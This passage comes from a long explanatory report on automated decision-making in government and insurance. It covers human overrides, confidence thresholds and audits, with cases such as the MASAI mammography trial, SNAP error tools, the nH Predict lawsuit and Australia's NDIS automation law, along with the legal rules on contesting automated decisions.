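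The known failures are also a biased sample. Each of these systems took money or care away from people, who then had a strong reason to complain. A tool that gave many people slightly too much would attract few complaints and might run for decades. People who are isolated or very ill may not manage to complain, so the worst failures do not always become known.

The cases also don't show that advisory tools are safer. HMRC staff suspended Child Benefit payments by hand, and the result was still a scandal. To compare advisory tools with systems that staff cannot override, researchers would need a list of both, drawn up before anyone knew how they had performed, and a random sample of decisions from each. No country seems to have published such a list.

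Scandals are more useful for showing how long a failure can last. Robodebt continued for more than two years after tribunal members first ruled against it. The unlawful penalties against job seekers continued for 27 months. In each case, individuals could complain about their own results, but correcting one result did not change the next. Staff overrides have the same limitation unless the agency counts them and looks for patterns.

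### A binding calculation that mostly works

Income tax in Denmark is a better-documented success. Employers, banks and pension funds report figures directly to the tax authority, which uses them to calculate most people's tax. No official reconsiders an ordinary employee's assessment. This is what Zouridis and colleagues call a system-level bureaucracy, and most Danes deal with it every year without trouble.

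The evidence for its accuracy comes from audits, not complaints. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on an experiment covering more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. Auditors found that people had failed to declare only about 0.3% of the income that employers and other third parties reported, compared with about 42% of the income that they alone were responsible for reporting.

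The auditors were looking mainly for unpaid tax, so the audits are weaker evidence about people who paid too much. They also date from the 2000s. But because the authority chose people at random, the result includes taxpayers who never noticed or disputed anything, whom a count of appeals would miss.

Several features help a binding tax calculation work. It uses facts that others have already recorded for their own purposes, and the law specifies exactly what follows from them. Taxpayers can see the figures and add many missing deductions themselves, although the employer usually has to correct a wrong wage. The people whose affairs fit the system worst, such as the self-employed, supply much of their own information. The authority can also refund any excess tax. A binding tool for home care needs to be right more often at the outset, because nothing can make up for ten months in which an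 older person went without help.

Even a capable tax authority can make serious mistakes with automation. In 2015, Denmark shut down EFI, an automated system for collecting debts owed to public bodies, after lawyers found it had pursued some debts unlawfully. The system had to combine records from many public bodies under different legal rules, and some of the debts were too old to collect. The authority had much less reliable information about those debts than about an employee's wages.

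## Ways of routing exceptions and how well they work

Denmark's tax authority automated wages far more successfully than old debts, which it knew much less about. An agency can make a similar distinction within a single queue by letting software decide the cases it handles well and sending the rest to staff. It can also allow overrides under certain conditions, or trust some staff more than others. These methods all depend on knowing which cases or people to trust.

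### Sending doubtful cases to staff

Many statistical models attach a probability to each answer. An agency can set a threshold, accept every answer whose probability is above it, and refer the other cases to staff.

| Software's confidence in its answer | Cases | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 600 | 6 |
| 90% to 99% | 250 | 12 |
| 70% to 90% | 100 | 20 |
| Below 70% | 50 | 20 |

If the software decides everything, it makes 58 mistakes. Suppose staff get 10% of cases wrong, whichever cases they see. If the agency refers the 150 cases below 90% to staff, they make 15 mistakes and the software makes 18, for a total of 33. If it refers all 400 cases below 99%, staff make 40 mistakes and the software makes 6, for a total of 46. The total rises because the software would have gotten only about 5% of the 250 extra cases wrong.

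Real staff would probably make more mistakes on doubtful cases than on easy ones, so an agency has to measure their accuracy on each kind before it chooses a threshold. Even at the best threshold in this example, 18 wrong answers take effect without human review.

Some of those 18 may be exceptions, because a model can give a very confident prediction for a case unlike any in its training data. Suppose a model learns from households of one to six people that each additional person doubles the odds of a mistake in a benefit payment. The odds are 1 to 16 for someone living alone and 1 to 1 for a household of five. For 12 people living at one address, the model extends this pattern to odds of 128 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. But the 12 may be three families who buy food separately and should have three claims. The threshold would send the household of five to staff, because a probability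 of 50% is the least certain, and leave the case of the 12 to the software.

More complex models can make the same mistake in less obvious ways. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network gives its answer a confidence score of almost 100% for nearly any input far enough from its training data. Designers can add a separate check for unfamiliar cases, such as a rule that refers every household of more than six. But the check can use only recorded facts, so it would not have helped the British mother with sepsis, whose missed flight looked like any other flight in HMRC's data.

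### The MASAI mammography trial

Breast screening provides the best trial of software that decides how much human attention a case gets. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week that mostly show no cancer, and notes a shortage of radiologists in these programmes.

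The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested whether software could choose which scans needed a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to reading with the software, which scored how suspicious each scan looked from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Suspicious scans therefore got a second reader, but these are not always the scans the software is least sure about.

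*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false alarms. The reading workload fell by 44.2%, which follows almost directly from the rule. If 12% of scans have two readers and the rest have one, 1,000 scans need 1,120 readings instead of 2,000.

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. A rise in these cancers would suggest that single readers were missing too many. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the rate was 12% lower with the software, or about 1.6 per 1,000 women compared with 1.8. Chance could explain the difference, because the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth. But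 it was enough to show that the software was not substantially worse, which was the researchers' aim. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with the software, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Screening with the software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Some may never have caused harm, and the trial cannot yet show how many.

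The trial also tested two changes at once. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software both sorted the scans and supported radiologists' decisions. A radiologist who knows that a scan scored 10 may look at it more closely, so the extra cancers detected may be due more to this support than to the sorting.

The sorting itself can miss cancers. In another group of women, the version of the software that MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had just one reader. A second reader would not have found all of these cancers, because some were probably too small to see at the time. A newer version of the software gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but the share for interval cancers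 stayed almost the same.

A hospital also has to keep checking its threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past scans from five British screening services and found that it detected more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran the software on new scans at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

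### Overrides that need a reason or approval

With referral, the software chooses which cases staff see. An agency can instead let staff override any result if they give a written reason or get a supervisor's approval, as Allegheny County does for its highest scores. This requirement takes time, and it helps only if it stops more bad overrides than good ones.

Suppose staff overrides correct 50 mistakes and introduce 90. If the requirement stops half of the good overrides and half of the bad ones, the rest correct 25 mistakes and introduce 45, so overrides still do more harm than good. If it stops ten of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones, the rest correct 40 mistakes and introduce 30, and overrides become worthwhile.

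Probation and parole agencies have long experience with overrides. Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which places people in one of four risk levels based on facts such as their criminal record, employment and drug use. The level guides how closely an officer supervises them. To change the level, an officer must give a reason and get a supervisor's approval. Policy specifically allows changes for some groups, including people with convictions for sex offences.

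In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Thomas Cohen and colleagues compared the original risk levels with the adjusted ones. The adjusted levels were no better at predicting rearrest and tended to be worse. James Wormith and colleagues had found in 2012 that overrides of a different tool in Ontario also reduced accuracy. Requiring a reason or approval for overrides evidently did not screen out enough of the bad ones in these systems.

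But officers may not have intended all of their overrides as forecasts. Most of the overrides moved people to higher risk levels, often because of a sex offence. Someone with such a conviction may be unlikely to be rearrested for anything, but a new sex offence would do grave harm. An officer could accept the tool's forecast and still want to watch that person closely. It would be clearer to record this as a decision about supervision and leave the risk level unchanged.

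*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines what happened after parole officers in Georgia overrode the level of supervision that a tool recommended. The tool scored people from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10. The study covered 8,352 people whose scores were next to one of these boundaries. Officers overrode the recommendation for about a quarter of them.

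Within three years, police had rearrested 62% of people whose officers followed the tool, 55% of those whose officers chose stricter supervision than it recommended and 63% of those whose officers chose lighter supervision. After adjustment for differences such as criminal record, stricter overrides were associated with rearrest rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. Lighter overrides made no detectable difference, which suggests that officers may have saved time with little loss of safety.

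People whom officers moved to a stricter supervision level were rearrested less often, so the overrides look wrong if they are read as forecasts. Assamidanov and Powell think closer supervision prevented crimes. Rearrest rates alone cannot show whether officers misjudged the risk or supervision reduced it, because a higher level both records a view of the risk and changes how an officer treats the person.

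Assamidanov and Powell also argue that officers chose riskier people for stricter supervision, so its true benefit may be larger. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. People under stricter supervision were about a year older than those whose officers followed the tool, and had fewer past arrests for property and drug offences but more for violence. They may therefore have been less likely to be rearrested for any offence, even if their officers feared a more serious one. Assamidanov and Powell describe the assignment of officers as random, but each officer still chose whom to override. They also give the number of stricter overrides as 1,254 in one place and 941 in another. Georgia would have to vary supervision at random among borderline cases to find out whether closer supervision helps.

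### More discretion for staff with a good record

Some bail judges did better than their tool while most did worse, so an agency might restrict overrides in general but allow them for staff who have used them well. This sounds fair and sensible, but no published trial seems to have tested it, and the records it needs are hard to collect.

The agency would need to record what the tool recommended, what the staff member decided and what happened afterwards, and to assign cases more or less at random. If a manager gives the hardest files to the best caseworker, her results may look worse than those of a weaker colleague. The outcome also has to be visible whichever way the caseworker decides, which rules out many decisions about detention or child protection.

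Caseworkers also make too few overrides to tell skill from luck. In a hypothetical agency, 60 caseworkers each make 20 overrides a year, and none has any skill, so every override has a 50% chance of being right. After one year, about 15 of them will have been right at least 60% of the time by luck. After five years and 100 overrides each, about two will still have a record that good. An agency that waits five years will promote fewer people by mistake, but many of the staff will have left and the tool may have changed.

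Test cases can provide evidence sooner. Radiologists in British breast screening regularly read scans whose correct answers are already known, through a scheme called PERFORMS. An agency could test caseworkers in a similar way on old files, including some in which the tool was wrong. This would work better for reading scans than for judging a family's need, where experts may not agree on the right answer. Test files also leave out what a caseworker learns by meeting someone, which may be the main reason to let her override the tool.

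This kind of discretion also means that two claimants with the same unusual circumstances would get different decisions if only one had a caseworker with permission to depart from the result. The agency could avoid this by letting any caseworker send a doubtful case to a colleague who has permission, but that colleague would soon have a backlog of cases.

### Learning from logs and audits

An override can help later cases if the agency keeps a log of the tool's result, the staff decision, the reason and the outcome. If caseworkers keep giving the same reason, designers may be able to add a field or change a rule. They should check the overrides before using them, because a model trained on every override will also learn the staff's mistakes.

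A log of overrides contains only the exceptions that staff noticed. Suppose software gets 100 exceptions wrong in a year, and staff notice and override 40 of them. The agency can learn from those 40 cases, but the other 60 are missing from the log. If staff become less attentive and notice only 20 of 100 the next year, the log gets shorter and the software appears to have improved.

To find the others, the agency has to audit a random sample of cases that nobody questioned. The auditor should decide each case from the original records before seeing the tool's answer. In this example, an audit of 500 such cases would find about three of the 60 missed exceptions, and would have a 5% chance of finding none. At an hour per case, the audit would take 500 hours to correct about three mistakes. Its main benefit is an estimate of how many mistakes remain, which the agency cannot get from override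 records, however many it has. An agency can find more mistakes by sampling unusual cases more heavily, as long as it keeps some purely random ones.

### Tools for finding food stamp errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, often called food stamps), which helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food, already has random audits. Every month, state reviewers examine a sample of cases that a computer selects. They check whether households get the right amount and whether decisions to refuse, suspend or end benefits were correct, according to the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *Food Assistance Program Quality Control Reviews*.

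States now have a strong reason to reduce errors in food stamp (SNAP) payments. Under a 2025 law, most states with an error rate of at least 6% will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the benefits themselves from October 2027, depending on the rate, according to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). The national rate was 10.6% in fiscal year 2025. It includes both underpayments and overpayments, and most of these errors are unintentional, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*. But the rate does not count eligible people whom a state wrongly refuses, as States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) points out.

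Several states are buying software to find errors. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, an article for *Newsweek*, describes the main purchases.

| State | What the software flags | Who checks | Results or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Possible errors and inconsistencies before staff approve a case | Eligibility specialists | 17,500 reviews in three months |
| Nevada (about $1 million) | Benefit decisions most likely to be wrong, ranked by a risk score | Caseworkers | $130,000 in monthly overpayments found in the first two months |
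| West Virginia (nearly $900,000) | The same software as Nevada | Caseworkers | Full operation expected by early 2027 |
| Florida ($4 million approved) | Likely payment errors | Not announced | None yet |

Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with fixed rules. The state's figures for it are hard to interpret. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes $150,000 in potential errors to about 1,500 reviews, or $100 per review. Blake attributes the same sum to all 17,500 reviews, which would be less than $9 each. Neither figure shows how many of the potential errors were real, and the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case.

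The $130,000 figure for Nevada comes from SAS (2026), which sells the software, and counts only overpayments. The software ranks cases by the amount of money at risk as well as the likelihood of an error. That makes sense for a state facing a possible $52 million bill, but it pushes small errors down the queue, including ones that matter a great deal to a poor household. Nevada says the tool has not led to any wrongful refusals or delays.

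The business radio programme Marketplace has called the new systems "untested". States may have tested them without publishing the results, but published evaluations cover only older and mostly simpler tools. A study for the US Department of Agriculture, *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy* (Thorn, Baier and colleagues, 2025), found that 15 of the 44 agencies that answered a survey used a tool to pick out cases at risk of error. Only one had developed its tool with machine learning. In Kansas, the tool was a checklist in a Word document showing caseworkers when to ask a supervisor for a second look.

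Thorn and colleagues applied three states' rules to random audit results from the year before each tool began. The tools in Kansas and Missouri left alone 95% and 91% of the cases without errors, but they missed many cases with errors. Rhode Island's tool caught most of the errors but also flagged many correct cases. A state with few reviewers might prefer a tool like those in Kansas and Missouri. Wisconsin lets its local offices limit the number of flagged cases to keep the work manageable, but staff time then determines which cases get a second look.

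Minnesota was the only state where Thorn and colleagues could test whether a tool reduced the error rate. After the tool arrived in 2016, the rate stayed below its median for three consecutive quarters, fewer than the eight the researchers had decided in advance to look for. A comparison with six agencies that had no tool was more favorable, showing a fall of 1.4 percentage points. However, those six included Guam and the US Virgin Islands, which may not be a good guide to what would have happened in Minnesota without the tool.

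*Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter from the ACLU of Michigan to the state, says that states need federal approval before they use machine learning to assess SNAP benefits. They must also describe how they will monitor the tool's accuracy and audit its actions if someone appeals. The ACLU asks whether Michigan obtained this approval, and requests test results and records of wrong outputs. It also asks whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its flag. A specialist who sees only a flag has to search the whole file for the problem, and may ask the family for more documents to be safe.

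Michigan could run MiCARA on cases it has already audited at random and publish how many errors the tool finds, how many it misses and how many correct cases it flags. To measure the effect on families, the state could withhold the flags in a random half of new cases and compare how many eligible people it refuses in each half. A rise in those refusals would not show up in the payment error rate, which could even fall if staff refused more of the complicated cases in which they tend to make mistakes.

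## Who answers for a wrong decision, and whether review corrects it

A family wrongly refused food stamps may struggle to find anyone who can explain the refusal and reverse it. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article, describes Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso, Texas, with his young daughter in 2022. He applied for food stamps, emergency cash and health insurance for her. They qualified, but the state refused them, and nobody he reached by phone could tell him why. Legal aid lawyers later blamed the state's automated eligibility system, which the consultancy Deloitte had built.

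### Four defences that can all be true

Staff, the agency, the software vendor and the legislature each control only part of an algorithmic decision, so each can blame the others when the decision is wrong.

| | What they control | Their usual defence | When it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline staff | The facts they enter and any override | They lacked the time, information or authority to decide differently | They had the missing fact and the power to use it |
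| Agency | Whether to use the tool, its settings, staffing and complaints | It applied the law and relied on the vendor's tests | It never tested the tool on its own cases, or kept using it after learning of a fault |
| Vendor | The code and what it tells the agency about its limits | It built what the contract specified | It knew of a fault and did not disclose it |
| Legislature | The rule, the budget and the right to appeal | It could not foresee every case | It learned of the harm and left the rule alone |

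Suppose a statute requires claimants to give a home address, and its drafters assumed that staff would make allowances for homeless people. The agency applies the requirement by asking a programmer to write code that rejects any claim without an address. The caseworker has no button for making an exception. A homeless applicant gets nothing, although nobody decided that homeless people should be refused, and the drafters, agency, programmer and caseworker can each truthfully defend what they did.

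The duty to correct a wrong decision should usually fall on the agency, whoever is to blame, because only the agency can pay the applicant, reopen similar cases and change both the system's settings and the vendor's contract. The agency can then try to recover its costs from a vendor that hid a fault. Holding the caseworker responsible first is easier, but it risks creating what Elish called a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system failure they had little control over.

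### Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A public agency would usually rely on a law, which must include suitable safeguards of its own.

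The word "solely" leaves the loophole Green described, in which an employee signs every result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to question, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

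The court did not set a numerical threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Counting how often staff agree with the score would be a poor measure of reliance, because they may agree without being influenced by it, as the Dane County judge mostly did. Decisions that staff record before seeing the score would be better evidence.

In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result. A company that claims the material is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides what the person may see.

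The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits and some that police and courts use. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. A person harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

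These high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The right to an explanation also applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which would leave out a calculation like Universal Credit's.

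The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to these rules took effect in February 2026, generally lets organisations automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Much of the protection therefore comes after the decision, and the person affected has to ask for it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers.

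### Due process in the United States

American law has focused on whether people can contest a decision, whether a person or a machine made it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered New York City's procedure for stopping welfare payments, which let recipients object in writing beforehand but gave them a hearing only after the payments had stopped. The court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required the hearing to come first, because a person cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on while waiting. Recipients were entitled to notice of the city's reasons, a chance to speak and question witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who explained the decision.

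Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court declined to require a hearing before the government ends someone's disability benefits. It told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. An automated system could shift this balance either way, because it may make fewer mistakes than caseworkers did, but a single fault can affect thousands of people.

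A hearing also achieves little if the recipient doesn't know what to argue against. The Contrarian complains that agencies follow *Goldberg* only in form when they send notices that give only a code as the reason. The federal court in Idaho dealt with a similar problem in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When budgets fell, the people affected sued.

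In 2016, the court ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The state had thrown out many of the records it collected to build the formula because they were incomplete or had errors. The court also faulted the state's explanations and appeals. The ruling affected more people than a series of successful appeals would have, because the state had to repair the method for everyone, including people who had never complained.

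Courts have set looser requirements for tools that advise a judge. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court let judges consider scores for reoffending risk and substance abuse when sentencing. Judges could use the scores to help choose a suitable programme or form of supervision, but could not lengthen a sentence because of a high score alone. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the case about COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a score on similar grounds. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year.

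Eric Loomis objected that he could not see how COMPAS weighed his answers, because its developer kept the weighting secret. The Wisconsin court replied that he could check the answers themselves and the public records behind the score. Checking them would reveal a conviction recorded against the wrong man, but not whether COMPAS gave a factor too much weight for everyone with a similar history.

Under these rulings, courts examine a tool most closely when nobody can depart from it. This makes some sense if judges use their freedom well, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not. A court that accepts a doubtful score because a judge may ignore it is assuming that judges use this freedom well, and it could have checked whether they do.

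### Australia lets computers exercise discretion

Australia has gone further than most countries in writing automation into law. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and the agency that runs it processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day. In May 2026, the government introduced a bill to let computers make some of the agency's decisions. Parliament passed it on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The automation provisions took effect on 27 August, according to *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide from the disability advocacy organisation PWDA.

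The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), published in July before the final amendments, sets out when a computer may make an "evaluative determination". This means exercising a discretion, making a judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that someone meets a requirement. The agency's chief executive must first publish a decision tree listing particular circumstances, which must be objective enough for a computer to recognise, and the outcome that always follows from each. Any case that does not match the list goes to a person.

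The memorandum's example is a claim for low-cost equipment, which the computer could approve if the item is below a price limit, on an approved list and consistent with the claimant's plan. Automatic approval seems harmless here and spares the claimant a wait. But a decision tree can also include circumstances in which it always refuses a claim. Someone whose recorded facts match those circumstances will be refused even if an unrecorded fact should change the decision.

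The law treats the computer's action as the chief executive's own, so the agency cannot say that nobody made the decision. The chief executive can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable" and backdate the replacement to the day of the original. People keep their existing rights of review, but the law creates no new ones. Where there is no right of review, the person depends on a complaint or on the chief executive noticing the mistake.

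Critics doubt that discretion can survive automation. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued that automating discretionary decisions is more dangerous than automating calculations because discretionary decisions have no single right answer. It warned that the bill would allow computers to decide a person's support needs and access to funding. The provisions the law initially lists are narrower and mostly concern claims and payments, but the minister can add others by an instrument that Parliament may disallow.

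PWDA reports the government's assurance that matters requiring judgement must go to a human. That assurance holds only for the judgement that remains once the decision tree is finished. The chief executive and the people who draft the tree exercise the rest in advance, as Zouridis and colleagues found with Dutch programmers. The public can at least read the tree. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a July amendment also requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. A week's notice leaves the public little time to test a new arrangement.

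Federal agencies do not yet have general rules for automated decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government asked the Attorney-General in July 2026 to develop a framework. It also describes research by the information regulator, which checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decisions and found that only four disclosed using them and none had published a policy on how. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that privacy policies must describe such decisions from 10 December 2026, including those that are only partly automated. Because these policies describe kinds of decision, a person may still not know whether a computer decided her own case.

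### What a reversal rate can and cannot show

All these systems depend heavily on people challenging mistakes. The same share of successful challenges can come from very different numbers of mistakes, so it is not a reliable way to judge the original decisions.

A hypothetical health insurer refuses 1,000 requests for treatment. Patients appeal 50 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 40, a reversal rate of 80%. Even if the insurer decided every appeal correctly, the total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 40, if none of the 950 refusals that nobody appealed were wrong, to 990, if all of them were.

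| Wrong refusals out of 1,000 | Corrected on appeal | Never corrected | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals as a share of all 15,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 0.3% |
| 130 | 40 | 90 | 80% | 0.9% |
| 800 | 40 | 760 | 80% | 5.3% |

Review corrects every mistake in the first row and only one in 20 in the last, yet the appeal figures are identical in every row. They also exclude treatment that the insurer wrongly approved, because no patient appeals against an approval.

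Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2018 that the plans had reversed 75% of the refusals that people appealed between 2014 and 2016, but that people had appealed only about 1% of refusals. In 2022, the inspector general's staff reported that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval in a random sample from one week in June 2019 had met Medicare's coverage rules.

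The two reports cover different years, and the 2018 figures include refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. Insurers can also reverse a refusal because they receive a document they did not have the first time. Even so, the random sample better shows how often insurers wrongly refuse a request, and its figure is serious, though much lower than the one from appeals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted 3.2 million full or partial refusals of advance approval in 2023. People appealed 11.7% of them and won at least part of what they wanted in 81.7% of those appeals. Insurers therefore changed about one refusal in ten, and most of the others had no formal review.

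### The nH Predict lawsuit

Confusion between these two rates recurs in the best-known lawsuit about an insurer's algorithm. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth ran the tool. According to their complaint, the company stopped paying for Gene Lokken's therapy after 19 days, although he was 91 and recovering from a broken leg and ankle. His family then paid for his care until he died the following year.

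The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, appeals have overturned fewer than two refusals in every 1,000, and the figures don't show whether the 998 that nobody appealed were correct.

The families also claim that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict forecast, and disciplined those who did not. If that is true, staff had the authority to depart from the forecast but risked discipline for doing so. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that doctors decide according to Medicare's rules.

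In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them. He let them pursue the claim that the company had broken its contract, which promised that clinicians would make these decisions. He also excused them from finishing Medicare's appeals process first. He did not decide whether the allegations are true.

A Senate subcommittee also found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while naviHealth took over more of the work. The rise does not prove that the additional refusals were wrong. But if the doctors were checking the tool's forecasts independently, the company should be able to show how often they rejected one.

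The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers in February 2024 that a forecast of this kind may assist a decision but cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care, and that they must consider the individual's condition. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce by reading the refusals alone, because a doctor who follows the forecast without thinking can still mention the patient's condition in the refusal.

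### Medicare's WISeR pilot

CMS has since brought similar methods into traditional Medicare, which seldom required advance approval. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in six states on 1 January 2026. Contractors use AI to help check requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. When CMS announced the model in June 2025, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request. A doctor can resubmit a refused request, or provide the service anyway and appeal if Medicare does not pay.

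The contractors receive a share of the money that Medicare saves through their reviews, which gives them an incentive to refuse. Naming a clinician as the decision-maker does not remove this incentive, because the clinician works for the contractor. Suppose a contractor earns $500 from each refusal, and people successfully challenge one wrongful refusal in ten. For every ten wrongful refusals, the contractor earns $5,000 and gives back $500. Wrongful refusals would remain profitable unless each reversal cost the contractor at least another $4,500.

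These amounts are invented, and CMS plans to adjust payments for quality and audit decisions, so the real incentive may be weaker. Auditing randomly chosen refusals would weaken it further, because an audit could find wrong refusals that patients had not challenged. The pilot itself may still be justified, since some of the services it covers have been targets of fraud or do little for many patients.

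A review can reach the right decision too late to help. In Indiana, an automated system cut off the benefits of Omega Young, a cancer patient who had missed an appointment to renew them because she was in hospital. The Contrarian reports that she won her appeal the day after she died. *Goldberg* was meant to prevent this. Paying benefits until the appeal is over would have protected her better than a more thorough hearing, though it would also cost money when the agency was right.

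### When software chooses whom to investigate

An agency that promises staff will make the decision can leave out that a model chose which cases they review. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The model does not change anyone's payment, and a member of staff examines each selected claim and makes the decision. The department says its reviews have prevented £1.7 billion in incorrect payments.

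This arrangement protects claimants from losing money because of a score alone, as long as the reviewer has proper evidence, but they still have to go through the review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so about four in five people reviewed had been paid correctly. That figure is for the review programme in general and does not show how well the new model selects claims. It could even be a good result, because if 5% of all claims contained an error, random selection would find errors in only 5% of reviews.

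The burden of review can still be unequal. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants, 500 of whom are receiving the wrong amount. The model selects 2,000 people from one group and 500 from the other for review, and staff, who make no mistakes, find errors in 21% of the reviews in each group.

| | Heavily selected group | Lightly selected group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 2,000 | 500 |
| Errors found | 420 of 500 | 105 of 500 |
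| People with correct payments who face a review | 1,580 | 395 |

Every review ends in the right decision, and the success rate is the same for both groups. But people with correct claims are four times as likely to be reviewed if they belong to the heavily selected group. In the other group, most errors go uncorrected, including any underpayments. The concern is practical, because the Lab says earlier departmental tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and people from outside the UK.

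A claimant would struggle to challenge being selected by the model. The department keeps some of the selection criteria confidential so that fraudsters cannot avoid them, and selection may not count in law as a significant decision because a person decides what happens to the payment. The SCHUFA judgment might support an argument that the real decision was made earlier, at selection, but British courts do not have to follow it. The department could find out whether some groups are affected more than others by reviewing some claims at random alongside those the model selects, then comparing error rates and selection rates for each group. It could do this without revealing the criteria.

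### When people see human involvement as fair

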